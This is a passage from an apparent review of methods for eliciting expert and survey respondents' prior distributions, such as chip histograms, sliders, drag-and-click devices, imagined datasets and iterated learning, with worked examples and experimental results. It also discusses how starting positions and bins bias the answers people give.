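The choice can change the prior a lot. If the first respondent moves one of her 20 chips from the middle bin to a new bin at 0.8, the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to about 0.15 and α + β falls from 20 to about 9. When the quantity is a share, such as the proportion of patients a drug cures, α + β works like the number of past cases that would carry the same weight as the expert's opinion, so moving one chip would cut that weight by more than half. If she had 100 chips, moving one would raise the standard deviation only to 0.11 and lower α + β to about 16.

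One specialist in Grigore and colleagues' study gave up on the histogram, saying "It can't be done with 20 crosses!" Another wanted more crosses but supposed that placing them would be tedious. *A Markov chain approach for ranking treatments in network meta‐analysis* proposes 100 chips, which clinicians can think of as 100 patients. More chips also require distinctions that the expert may not be able to make. An expert who can't say whether a bin deserves 23 chips or 26 will pick one anyway, and the record will look more exact than the belief. The way the analyst divides the range into bins also influences the answer, separately from the number of chips.

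### Sliders, dragged curves and handles

On a slider device, each bin has its own slider, which sets the height of a bar. The software divides each height by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The respondent does not have to do the arithmetic, but moving one slider changes every probability. If five sliders are at the same height, each bin has 20 per cent. If she doubles one of them, that bin rises to about 33 per cent and the others fall to about 17. With chips, she would have to decide which bins to take the extra probability from.

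In an older method, people type a number for each bin, and experimenters have rarely used it with more than five bins. Sliders also become laborious as the number of bins grows. To avoid this, Crosetto and De Haan (2022) designed a device called Click-and-Drag, described in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*. The respondent clicks to create points, the software joins them with straight lines, and the respondent drags the points up, down or sideways until the outline looks right. The software then reads the height of the line at each bin and rescales the heights, so adding bins requires no extra clicks.

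A handle device starts from a finished bell curve. On Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, a central handle slides the curve along the scale, and a handle on each side stretches it in that direction. Crosetto and De Haan could not obtain the site's code, so they built an imitation from the skew-normal distribution:

f(x) = (2/ω) × φ(z) × Φ(s × z), where z = (x − ξ)/ω

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The middle handle sets the location ξ, the distance between the outer handles sets the width ω, and the difference between their distances from the centre sets the skew s. When s is zero, the curve is a normal distribution. The respondent can only make curves that belong to this family, so no fitting step is needed afterwards, but she can't express a distribution with two peaks.

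### Copying a displayed distribution

In June 2022, Crosetto and De Haan ran a recovery test of typed numbers, sliders, Click-and-Drag and handles. They published their hypotheses beforehand, predicting that their own device would be the most accurate and the fastest. They recruited 372 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person one device, with 91 to 95 people per device.

Participants had to reproduce a target distribution shown as a bar chart in the corner of the screen. The target was a symmetric bell, a skewed bell, a distribution with two peaks, or an irregular distribution with random noise. Each shape appeared with 7, 15 and 30 bins, for twelve targets in total. Participants had 45 seconds for each target, then 15 seconds for each mirror image, and couldn't submit early. They earned one cent for every 5 points of accuracy, up to 20 cents for a perfect copy.

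The score was

accuracy = 100 × (1 − Σ|pᵢ − tᵢ|)

where pᵢ is the probability the participant gave to bin i and tᵢ is the target's. Putting 10 per cent of the probability in the wrong bins costs 20 points, because one bin then has too much and another too little. An empty chart scores zero.

| Average accuracy | Click-and-Drag | Sliders | Typed numbers | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | 61 | 49 | 43 | 47 |
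| 45 seconds | 66 | 60 | 52 | 49 |
| 15 seconds | 55 | 39 | 33 | 46 |
| 7 bins | 69 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 15 bins | 62 | 52 | 43 | 46 |
| 30 bins | 52 | 26 | 20 | 48 |
| Symmetric | 70 | 45 | 41 | 60 |
| Skewed | 68 | 48 | 41 | 56 |
| Two peaks | 54 | 50 | 43 | 37 |
| Irregular | 50 | 52 | 46 | 35 |

Click-and-Drag was the most accurate overall, with an average error of 39 points, compared with 51 for sliders, 53 for handles and 57 for typed numbers. It was also the quickest. Five seconds into the short trials, its users had reached about 20 points, while people using sliders or typed numbers had reached about 3.

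Its advantage depends on the number of bins and the time limit. With seven bins, sliders did just as well. With 30 bins and 15 seconds, a person has half a second for each slider, so many bars will still be at zero when time runs out. An expert setting a prior usually has minutes, and the interviews in Grigore and colleagues' study lasted 28 minutes on average. The experiment also showed the targets in a fixed order, from 7 bins to 30 and from long trials to short ones, so boredom may account for part of the decline.

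Even an error of 39 points is large, because it means about a fifth of the probability was in the wrong bins, although the shape was on the screen the whole time. Some of this error came from people who weren't trying.

### Drop-out, ratings and forecasts

Crosetto and De Haan counted a participant as giving up on a screen if they hardly touched the device and gained less than 5 points from its starting state. Participants gave up on an average of 1.0 of the 24 screens with Click-and-Drag, 1.5 with sliders, 4.1 with typed numbers and 11.4 with handles. About 45 per cent of Click-and-Drag users never gave up, compared with 26 per cent for sliders, 5 per cent for typed numbers and none for handles.

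The count for handles is hard to interpret because people started with a bell curve that earned money without any effort. They had less reason to adjust it and, on the bell-shaped targets, less room to improve. This may also be why accuracy with handles hardly changed with time or the number of bins. The problem is worse for a researcher who elicits real beliefs with a ready-made curve, because she can't tell a respondent who agrees with the curve from one who ignored it.

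When Crosetto and De Haan kept only the people who had given up on at most three screens, the averages were 62 for Click-and-Drag, 53 for typed numbers and 51 for sliders. Click-and-Drag still led these three, but typing overtook sliders, mainly because only 47 of the 91 typists remained, and they were presumably the most patient. Only two handle users remained, too few for their average of 67 to be informative.

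Participants also rated their device from 1 to 7, with lower scores better:

| Rating | Click-and-Drag | Sliders | Typed numbers | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to use | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Frustrating | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Difficult to understand | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

Click-and-Drag did better than handles on all three questions and better than typed numbers on frustration. Its other differences from the alternatives, including all those from sliders, were too small to distinguish from chance.

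Finally, participants used their device without payment to give their own beliefs about the highest temperature in New York City on 4 July 2022, two weeks away, and on the same day in 2042. The scale had 31 bins and ran from 60°F to 120°F.

| Average forecast | Click-and-Drag | Sliders | Typed numbers | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2022 | 87.7°F | 85.0°F | 85.8°F | 89.7°F |
| 4 July 2042 | 89.9°F | 87.1°F | 88.9°F | 91.7°F |

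The temperature in 2022 was 85°F. Crosetto and De Haan conclude that the device made little difference to the average forecast, and that people expected about 2.3°F of warming whichever device they used. The warming result is more reliable, because a device that shifts both forecasts equally doesn't change the difference between them. The average forecasts for 2022 differ by up to 4.7°F between devices, twice the expected warming, and the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect of the device.

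The shapes of the distributions did differ. About 8.5 per cent of slider users and 6.7 per cent of people who typed their answers put all their probability in a single 2°F bin, while nobody using Click-and-Drag or handles did. Few people can be certain of a temperature two weeks ahead, let alone twenty years ahead, so these respondents probably wanted to finish quickly. Click-and-Drag gave the smoothest distributions, but it joins points with straight lines, so it would produce fairly smooth answers whatever people believed.

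### What skill at copying shows about beliefs

A copying test measures how much the device itself hinders people. If they can't reproduce a shape they can see, they are unlikely to do better with one they have to imagine, so the test can rule a device out. On this evidence, researchers shouldn't ask online respondents to set 30 sliders in a few seconds.

Passing the copying test is weaker evidence, because the participant can compare two pictures and correct the differences by eye until they match, whereas a respondent with an opinion about schooling and income has no picture to compare with. Piccolotto, Öztank and colleagues argue in *Towards Visualization-Supported Uncertainty Elicitation* that experts don't have ready-made probability distributions and construct them when asked. If so, the device helps form the belief as well as record it. A person who starts from a bell curve may end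 up with a bell-shaped opinion, and copying tests cannot detect this because their target is fixed in advance.

The targets were also bar charts, which resemble the picture people make with sliders, and someone who thinks in terms of a best guess and a margin might find handles more natural. The experiment left out chips. The most similar method is the one Goldstein and Rothschild's participants used, building histograms by adding markers to bins. Those participants worked from memory of numbers they had just seen, which is closer to holding a belief.

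### Software for experts

Analysts who consult experts mostly use bins or direct questions about values. Mikkola and colleagues name two tools that offer the roulette method, SHELF and MATCH. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a procedure for running the whole exercise, with software that fits distributions to the answers. Soares, Colson and colleagues compare it with four other protocols for use in health care in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*. MATCH is a web tool on which the expert fills a grid with chips and the program proposes a distribution. In an example from Falconer and colleagues, it proposed a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1.03, which is highest near zero and trails off to the right.

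The software leaves the choice of distribution family to the analyst. Several distributions can fit 20 chips about equally well but differ in the tails, where the chips provide the least information. Crosetto and De Haan offer all four of their devices as free plug-ins for experiments and surveys.

### Chips against questions about values

The main alternative to chips in health research is to ask for values instead of probabilities. In the bisection method, the expert names a midpoint that the true value is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half the same way, which gives the three quartiles of her distribution. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reviews cost-effectiveness studies and lists seven applications that asked for values and ten that gave experts fixed ranges, six of which used chips and bins. More recent appraisals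 that needed long-term survival estimates mostly asked for values or limits, and only one clearly used chips, according to *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*.

Bojke and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with 72 health students. Each student ran an imaginary clinic, chose one of two pills for between 6 and 13 patients a day, and saw how many recovered. Afterwards the student gave a distribution for the proportion of all patients that the better pill would help. The game was the students' only source of information about the pill, so the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule. They avoided factual questions partly because a wrong answer could be due to either a bad method or a mistaken respondent, according to the design document, *Supplementary material 2*.

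Every student used both methods, once after 25 days with the better pill and once after 10 days in which results also varied more from day to day. The chips method provided twice as many chips as bins. Both methods put the centre of the distribution in the right place on average, but the students' standard deviations were typically almost four times the correct size after 25 days and about half the correct size after 10. So the students didn't adjust their uncertainty nearly enough to the amount of evidence. The difference between the methods was small by comparison. Bisection gave even wider distributions than chips after 25 days, and the two were about equal after 10.

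Part of the error may come from how the researchers fitted the distributions. The students first gave limits they thought the proportion was "very unlikely" to cross, and the researchers treated these as a 98 per cent interval when they fitted a beta distribution. A student who meant 90 per cent would appear too confident. The researchers fitted the curves after the session, so the students never saw them.

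About 43 per cent of the students called chips easy, against 24 per cent for bisection, and 65 per cent would choose chips next time. They may also have been less attached to the answers they gave with chips. In a later part of the experiment, 20 of 35 people who used chips changed their distribution after seeing what was presented as a summary of a group's views, compared with 12 of 37 who used bisection.

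There is less evidence from practising experts. Johnson and colleagues tested the chips method with 12 specialists, who judged three-year survival among patients with pulmonary hypertension, and found it feasible, valid and reliable. Grigore and colleagues invited 27 urologists and oncologists, interviewed seven, and compared a 20-cross histogram with a "hybrid" method, in which the expert gives the lowest, highest and most likely values, the software makes four intervals from them, and the expert types a probability for each. Because the hybrid method asks for probabilities as well as values, the comparison bears only indirectly on bisection.

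The specialists estimated what proportion of patients with a rare spinal complication of prostate cancer treatment would become paralysed. Those who finished found the histogram slightly easier, but five of the seven would choose the hybrid method in future, and one said it had made them think harder. When Grigore and colleagues averaged the six answers, the histogram gave a mean of 0.10 and the hybrid method a mean of 0.14, with a slightly wider spread. The difference changed the estimated cost of a year of healthy life from about £174,000 to about £163,000. Both are far above what the British health service will normally pay, so the choice of method didn't affect the decision, but it could easily do so for a treatment whose cost is close to the limit.

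Bojke and colleagues allow either chips or questions about values, and suggest that fixed intervals may suit experts who are new to elicitation or whom nobody can train in person. *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA* tested methods on an artificial thymus for children born without a working one. Participants found the histogram harder to understand than a version with four fixed intervals. The paper recommends reserving the histogram for technically trained people, although its finer bins seemed to give more precise results. Fixed intervals may therefore be easy for beginners only when there are few of them, which also limits how much of the distribution's shape they can record.

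## Inferring a prior from imagined or chosen datasets

Chips, sliders and drawn lines all require people to show their uncertainty directly, as the width of a cone or the share of chips in a bin. With other methods, people answer questions only about data. They predict outcomes, pick the most believable of several made-up samples or build a sample of their own, and software works out which prior would explain their answers. People don't have to think about regression coefficients, but the software has to assume how beliefs produce answers, and the width of the prior depends heavily on that assumption.

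### Predicting outcomes at chosen values

In the 1980 procedure of Kadane and colleagues, the expert predicts the outcome at several settings of the predictors. At each setting she gives a median, then the values she thinks the outcome has a 25, 12.5 and 6.25 per cent chance of exceeding.

The medians alone give the slope. If the respondent predicts an average monthly income of 3,200 dollars for people with 12 years of schooling and 4,800 for people with 16, her best guess for the slope is 0.4 thousand dollars per year of schooling.

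Her uncertainty about the slope is harder to work out because it depends on whether she expects her two predictions to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the slope is 0.6 × √2 / 4 ≈ 0.21. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it is only about 0.07, because an error that shifts both predictions equally doesn't change the slope. Kadane and colleagues therefore show the expert hypothetical data and ask again. Suppose she is told that people with 12 years of schooling earned 600 dollars more than she predicted. She should then raise her other prediction by 540 dollars if the correlation is 0.9, and leave it unchanged if the correlation is zero.

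Garthwaite and Dickey point out that people revise their opinions too little when they see hypothetical data, a bias psychologists call conservatism. If the respondent raises her prediction by only 300 dollars, the program will calculate a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation for the slope of 0.15, more than twice the correct value.

Garthwaite and Dickey's own method uses only one hypothetical observation, and that one concerns scatter. For the coefficients, they tell the expert that she must predict the result of an experiment, with a larger reward for a more accurate prediction, and let her choose the settings. The settings she picks are informative because uncertainty about a straight line is smallest at one point and grows on either side of it. If x* is that point,

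variance at x = variance at x* + (x − x*)² × variance of the slope

Suppose the respondent says she could best predict average income at 12 years of schooling, and gives quartiles of 2.8 and 3.6 there. The program then picks a second point, a quarter to a half of the predictor's range away. At this point, 16 years, her quartiles are about 4.1 and 5.5. The two pairs of quartiles correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.6 and 1.0, so the variance of the slope is (1.0² − 0.6²)/4² = 0.04 and its standard deviation is 0.2.

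She never had to think about a slope or revise an opinion, but the answer is sensitive to how she sets the second interval. With a standard deviation of 0.8 at 16 years, the figure for the slope would fall to 0.13. Intervals of equal width at both points would imply that she was certain of the slope. The method also doesn't allow categorical predictors or curved terms.

Later versions of the approach are graphical. In *Prior distribution elicitation for generalized linear and piecewise-linear models* (Garthwaite, Al-Awadhi and colleagues, 2013), the expert plots her medians and the program joins them with straight segments. An expert who thinks that only the sixteenth year of schooling raises income can draw that, which she could not do with Line + Cone. *Elicitation of Subjective Probability Distributions* (Elfadaly, 2012) adds ways to record that an expert's errors about different predictors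 may be related, whereas the earlier method treated them as independent. To capture these relationships in *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023), the expert gives only new medians under each hypothetical result, because revising a whole interval is harder.

Elfadaly and Garthwaite use hypothetical data to estimate how sure an expert is about scatter. Some experts had told them that a single made-up observation was too trivial to change their minds, so their program shows five sets, of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 differences, as arrows on a scale. After each set the expert clicks on her new median, and the program averages the five resulting estimates.

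Here conservatism makes people look more confident than they are, because the program treats a small revision as a sign of confidence. The program also accepts only clicks consistent with the expert's first answer. If her first answer was 3 and the first hypothetical difference is 1.5, she can click only between about 1.9 and 3.0. Hahn objects to constraints of this kind because they depend on the first answer being accurate, so an early mistake can distort later answers.

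### Choosing the most plausible dataset

*Graphical methods in prior elicitation* (Casement and Kahle, 2017) describes a method in which the expert sees several hypothetical future datasets as graphs and clicks on the one she thinks most likely, instead of making predictions. After a series of rounds, an algorithm converts her selections into a prior.

The expert first picks a model for the data, such as the Bernoulli distribution for yes-or-no outcomes, and completes a training step. Falconer and colleagues report the claim that the method requires less training and statistical knowledge than others, but note that the expert still has to know which distribution to start from. The method covers only one variable at a time, so it can elicit a belief about incomes but not about how income changes with schooling.

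The number of observations in each picture also matters. Suppose a doctor is certain that a drug helps 30 per cent of patients. In samples of 20 patients drawn at that rate, the share helped has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a sample with 40 per cent would not surprise her. In samples of 200, the standard deviation is about 3 points. An algorithm has to separate this sampling variation from her uncertainty about the drug. Otherwise, an expert who is certain will seem unsure when the samples are small.

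### How many points a person imagines

Building a dataset by hand gives people more freedom. Suppose the respondent imagines five workers:

| Years of schooling | Imagined income | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 3.2 | −1.4 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4.9 | 5.6 | −0.7 |

The fitted line is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the points. Its slope is

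b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 16/40 = 0.4

The estimated scatter around the line is

s = √(Σ differences² / (n − 2)) = √(4.9/3) ≈ 1.28

and the standard error of the slope is

SE = s / √Σ(x − x̄)² = 1.28/√40 ≈ 0.20

An analyst who starts with no opinion and treats these workers as real data ends up with a distribution centred on 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, the same prior that the respondent held in the earlier examples. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010) explains that a perfect expert's opinion should resemble a real sample of some size m, and that the prior is the posterior this sample would produce.

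Choosing m then amounts to stating a level of confidence, and the respondent may not realize this. If she enjoys the task and imagines 20 workers, spread over the same years of schooling and with the same scatter, the sum under the square root rises from 40 to 160 and the standard error halves to 0.10, though she may have meant only to add detail. After the survey that estimated the slope at 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2, the analyst will expect her estimate to be 0.34 instead of 0.25.

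Drawing the points too neatly has the same effect. If she puts all five workers exactly on the line, the standard error is zero and no survey data could change the resulting prior. If she instead draws incomes as scattered as she believes they are, with a standard deviation of 3, she needs about 28 workers to convey a standard deviation of 0.2 for the slope, and few people would arrive at that number by instinct.

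### PriorWeaver

Xiao and colleagues designed PriorWeaver for analysts who know regression but not Bayesian statistics. The analyst adds imaginary people by clicking on cells in a histogram for each variable, or by selecting a region of a scatterplot for the program to fill. A third view has a vertical axis for each variable and shows each person as a line crossing all the axes. There the analyst can connect an unattached age to an unattached income, or generate complete people of a certain type, such as older workers with little schooling and moderate pay.

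To turn the dataset into priors, the program discards people with incomplete data, draws 50 of the rest at random with replacement, and fits the regression model to them. It repeats the draw and the fit 100 times, then fits a standard distribution to the 100 estimates of each coefficient.

Because every draw has 50 rows, the width of the prior does not depend on how many people the analyst invents. Analysts therefore no longer state their confidence by accident, but the designers' choice of 50 now helps set it for them. From the five workers in the table, PriorWeaver would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 for the slope, a quarter of what the respondent meant. An analyst who had read one small survey and another who had read forty would get the same prior if they built the same dataset. Either could widen it only by scattering the imaginary people more, which would misstate how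 much they believe people vary.

Xiao and colleagues tested PriorWeaver with 17 students, researchers and recent graduates, none of whom had ever run a Bayesian analysis. Each participant set priors for two models, using PriorWeaver for one and a comparison tool for the other. One model predicted exam scores from study hours and attendance, and the other predicted gym members' weight from height and exercise. In the comparison tool, participants drew a histogram for each coefficient, much as experts do with chips.

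With the comparison tool, 15 of the 17 participants struggled to express what they knew as coefficients, and ten used trial and error. One reasoned on paper that a student with maximum study hours and perfect attendance should score 100, so each coefficient should be around 0.5. With PriorWeaver, 14 started from the histograms and then linked the variables. Participants rated PriorWeaver higher for comfort, clarity and ease of expression, and said that its final priors matched their knowledge better. Predictions from its first-round priors were also closer to the final predictions than they were with the comparison tool, and by the final round most of the predicted exam scores lay between 20 and 100.

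These results show that beginners find it easier to build data than to draw distributions for coefficients. They are weaker evidence that the priors match what participants believed, since Xiao and colleagues had no separate record of those beliefs and relied on ratings and on whether the predictions looked reasonable. Asking for coefficients is also about the hardest alternative they could have picked, and comparing the tool with one where participants tilt a line would have been a more demanding test. Four participants found the view that links all the variables tedious or hard to learn, and one had opinions about only some of the relationships the tool required.

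### Examples with stated plausibilities

Pitcan also starts from imagined examples but has the expert say how plausible each one is. The program picks the distribution whose density p comes closest to the stated plausibilities zᵢ at the examples xᵢ, by minimising

Σ (c × p(xᵢ) − zᵢ)²

The constant c lets experts use their own scales. Here the least-squares fit is to a probability curve, so the examples can be slopes as well as workers. If the respondent gives a slope of 0.4 a plausibility of 1, and slopes of 0.2 and 0.6 a plausibility of 0.61 each, the best-fitting normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.2. Twelve examples on the same curve would give the same distribution, so using more examples no longer implies more confidence.

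The width now depends on how well people report plausibility. Nobody has yet tested the method on people, so Pitcan used 11 datasets in which participants estimated how many people die each year from various causes. They overestimated rare causes relative to common ones, and their estimates rose roughly with the square root of the true frequencies. Even after Pitcan allowed for this, the remaining errors were between 79 and 197 per cent, and plausibilities stop helping when errors exceed about 60 per cent.

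Pitcan argues, reasonably, that recalling death counts is harder than comparing one's own beliefs, but the square-root pattern would be a problem on its own. The respondent's plausibilities would become 1 and 0.78, and the program would infer a standard deviation of 0.28. Her best guess would not change, because the distortion is the same on both sides.

### Prior predictive checks

Once a program has produced a prior, the analyst can check it by looking at the data it predicts. In a prior predictive check, the computer draws a slope, a height and a scatter from the prior, simulates outcomes from them, and repeats. The simulated outcomes follow the distribution

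p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

which averages the model's predictions over everything the person considers possible. PriorWeaver shows ten such simulations and their average, next to the histogram the analyst built.

This simulation uses the respondent's prior for the slope, an average income of 4.0 at 14 years of schooling and a scatter of 3. For people with 10 years of schooling, the simulated incomes have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of about 3.1, so about 22 per cent are negative. Her belief about the slope may not be the problem, because the normal model permits negative incomes. She would have to cut the spread to about 1.2 to make them rare.

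The natural reaction to a bad prior predictive check is to change the prior, even if the fault lies in the model. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a social scientist sees negative incomes in the check and adds older people with little education and positive incomes until the negative incomes disappear. She is happy with the result, but she may have distorted her prior to compensate for a fault in the model, which PriorWeaver does not let her change. The check can also raise false alarms. The program draws each predictor separately, so it may simulate a 20-year-old with 20 years of schooling even if the analyst never built one.

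A prior that passes the check may still not match the respondent's beliefs, because different priors can predict nearly the same outcomes. At 18 years of schooling, a standard deviation of 0.5 for the slope and a scatter of 2.4 give almost the same spread of incomes as the respondent's 0.2 and 3. This matters most for methods that search automatically for a prior whose predictions match the expert's, such as those in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues) and *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation* (Bockting, 2026). These methods need answers at several values of the predictor to distinguish between such priors.

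### Chains of guesses and choices

Iterated learning lets psychologists infer priors from people's guesses alone. One person learns from some data and makes a guess, a computer generates new data from that guess, and the next person learns from the new data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment in which the first person sees 20 points scattered around the falling line Y = 1 − X. In experiments like this, the falling line usually becomes a rising one after a few people, and Chazelle and Wang conclude that participants share a hidden prior. This fits a separate finding that people learn rising lines more readily than falling ones, which *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) lists as well established.

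The chain ends at the prior because each person's guess combines the data with what she already believed, so the starting line has less influence at each step. Suppose everyone has the respondent's prior for a slope, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2, and each person sees data with a standard error of 0.2. If the first data come from a slope of −1, the guesses average −0.3 for the first person, then 0.05, 0.23 and 0.31 for the next three. After ten people the starting line hardly matters, and the guesses vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

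This works only under strong assumptions. According to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), the theory requires all learners to share the same prior and the same understanding of how data arise. If half the learners expected a rising line and half a falling one, the chain would produce a mixture that matched no learner's prior.

The method also requires people to answer by drawing at random from their posterior, an assumption that *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines. If they instead gave their best guess each time, which is how most people would interpret the question, the guesses in the example would have a standard deviation of only about 0.12. Their centre would still be right, so chains are more reliable evidence of what people expect than of how sure they are. *The Human Kernel* (2015) notes that these experiments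 have shown data points one at a time, and that people might have different expectations when they see a whole graph.

In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, participants make choices instead of guesses. In the computing technique it is named after, a program explores a distribution by proposing small changes and accepting or rejecting each one. In the version with people, the participant accepts or rejects the changes, as in the choice task that Karduni and colleagues used to check Line + Cone. Researchers have used this method to study beliefs about faces, colour names and the strength of causes, according to *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024).

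The chain settles on the respondent's prior only if she chooses each option in proportion to how plausible she finds it. She should pick a slope of 0.4 over one of 0.6 about 62 per cent of the time. If she sensibly picks the likelier line every time, the chain will settle on 0.4 and she will look certain. Casement and Kahle's second strategy also uses a version of this technique, so an expert who always clicks on the best-looking dataset could cause the same problem.

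### Working back from imagined conclusions

The opening example used Bayes' rule to calculate what the respondent should conclude from a survey. In *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024) do the reverse. They ask a person what she would conclude from various imaginary results, then find the prior that best explains her answers.

If a respondent's best guess is 0.4 without data and 0.25 after a survey that finds 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, she has moved halfway to the survey's result. Her prior therefore carries the same weight as the survey, so its standard deviation is 0.2. If she moved only to 0.34, it would be 0.1. The respondent gives only best guesses, and the elicitor infers how sure she was from how far they move.

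With many scenarios the answers will not agree exactly, so Ouyang and colleagues choose the prior mean and precision that minimise the typical gap between the expert's answers and those that Bayes' rule implies:

gap = √( (1/K) × Σ (answerₖ − posterior meanₖ)² )

A gap of zero means that a single prior explains all K answers.

They tried this with ten clinicians connected to a Canadian trial of walking exercise after a stroke. The clinicians were asked how much the distance patients could walk in six minutes under usual care had changed between 2021 and 2022. Each answered 16 scenarios. One had no data, and the other 15 combined samples of 10, 30 or 100 patients with either no change or a change of 10 or 30 metres in either direction. The best-fitting means ranged from a decline of 30.8 metres to a gain of 3.8, and the gaps ranged from 1.2 metres to 21.7.

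The clinicians then received written feedback explaining that an answer should lie between their no-data guess and the observed result, and closer to the result when the sample is larger. Seven revised their answers. Of the five whose gaps had been about 6 metres or more, four reduced them to below 4 metres. Because the feedback described what consistent answers look like, part of the improvement may only show that the clinicians followed instructions. Some also felt pressured to revise.

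Consistent answers can also come from an implausible prior. The most consistent clinician had a prior standard deviation of 0.2 metres at first and zero after revising, so no trial could persuade this person that anything had changed. Conservatism, the habit of revising beliefs too little, would also make other people's priors seem narrow.

The scenarios give averages and sample sizes but not how much patients differ from each other. The calculation requires that figure, and the prior's inferred standard deviation is proportional to it. If a clinician pictures patients as half as varied as the statistician assumes, her prior will come out twice as wide as it should. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare their priors with those from another method. A comparison based on consistency would favor their method, which picks the prior that makes the expert's answers as consistent as possible.

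## How starting positions, bins and axes shift the answer

A graphical device has to show the respondent something before she answers, such as a slider handle, a row of bins or an axis with two ends. These features can shift her answer even though they provide no evidence about education and income. They tend to shift everyone's answers the same way, so the distortion doesn't show up as disagreement between respondents.

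### Where the handle starts

Most of the evidence on starting positions comes from web surveys, in which people use sliders mainly for ratings. *Where Should I Start?* reports four experiments, with 3,744, 490, 697 and 902 respondents. On 101-point scales, such as "feeling thermometers" for rating how warmly people feel towards someone, significantly more respondents answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started there. On 21-point and 7-point scales, the starting position had no significant or consistent effect. A slider for correlations from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.02 has 101 positions, so it resembles the scales on which the starting position mattered.

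Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021), in *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, also found that the slider's starting position affected answers in two surveys of students at the University of Trento (6,343 and 4,124 respondents). Smartphone users seemed more sensitive to it. The researchers describe their results on anchoring, the pull of an answer towards a value the person saw first, as inconclusive.

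Dragging may be part of the cause. According to *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, people who drag a handle pay attention to each option they pass, which makes them more likely to stop there. Their answers end up closer to the start than those of people who click buttons. The effect disappears when people click directly on their answer on the slider, and it reverses when the slider starts on the right. Stanford (2025) describes some participants in the same research "whipping" the handle, or swiping it quickly to one end. On a slider for uncertainty, whipping the handle to the bottom would record a prior so narrow that no data could change it.

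### A model of the pull

Suppose that people stop a little short of where they meant to go:

report = belief + w × (start − belief)

The weight w is the share of the distance from the starting position to their own belief that respondents fail to cover. If w is 0, the starting position doesn't matter, and if w is 1, nobody moves the handle.

A researcher can estimate w by randomising the start. Suppose she asks for the correlation between schooling and income. Half the respondents see the handle at -0.5 and give an average answer of 0.25, and the other half see it at 0.5 and give an average of 0.35. The two groups should hold the same beliefs on average, so the difference must come from the start. Moving the start by 1 moved the answers by 0.1, which gives w = 0.1. The average belief is then

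belief = (report − w × start) / (1 − w) = (0.25 + 0.05) / 0.9 ≈ 0.33

and the second group gives the same figure, (0.35 − 0.05)/0.9.

Randomising the starting position is not enough without this last step. The average of all the answers is 0.30, which is still too close to zero because the starting positions average zero. A handle fixed at the middle of the scale has the same fault, although it looks neutral.

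The method also needs many people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 and 100 people see each starting position, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.06. The true w could then be between zero and about 0.2, and the average belief between 0.30 and 0.38.

A slider's starting position can do more harm when it pulls the reported uncertainty than when it pulls the best guess. Suppose w is 0.3 and a slider for the standard deviation runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. A respondent whose standard deviation is 0.1 will report 0.22. She should move a fifth of the way towards a survey estimate with a standard error of 0.2, but a researcher who trusts the slider will expect her to move more than halfway. Such a pull might explain the nearly constant uncertainty that Koonchanok and colleagues recorded.

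The formula describes the averages but not the psychological process that produces them. In the traditional account, people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for such one-directional adjustment.

### Untouched handles

The same averages can arise even if nobody stops short. Suppose that nine in ten respondents report their beliefs exactly, with an average of 0.33, and the rest press "next" without touching the handle. The group that starts at −0.5 will average 0.9 × 0.33 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25, and the group that starts at 0.5 will average about 0.35, as before.

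Here the researcher should discard the untouched answers and leave the others alone. If she applies the formula to everyone, it will change an accurate report of 0.6 to 0.72 when the handle started at -0.5. She needs to look at the individual answers to find out which problem she has. Untouched handles produce a spike at the starting value, whereas insufficient adjustment shifts all the answers slightly without a spike. The heaps of answers in *Where Should I Start?* look more like the result of untouched handles, or of people moving the handle away and then back to where it began.

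Software can record whether a person touched the handle, but someone whose answer is the starting value may see no reason to touch it. In *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, a slider measuring support for a video started at zero, and the software counted an untouched slider as missing. To report no support, participants had to click on the handle and bring it back to zero. The question had a notable number of missing answers, probably because some participants did not realise this.

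In *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015) tested sliders whose handles started on the left, in the middle, on the right or outside the scale. Their 3,598 respondents used phones, tablets or computers, and were told to click on the handle if their answer was where it began. Despite this instruction, middle and right starts led to more missing answers and more response-style bias (a habit of favouring certain parts of a scale) than left starts, according to the literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*.

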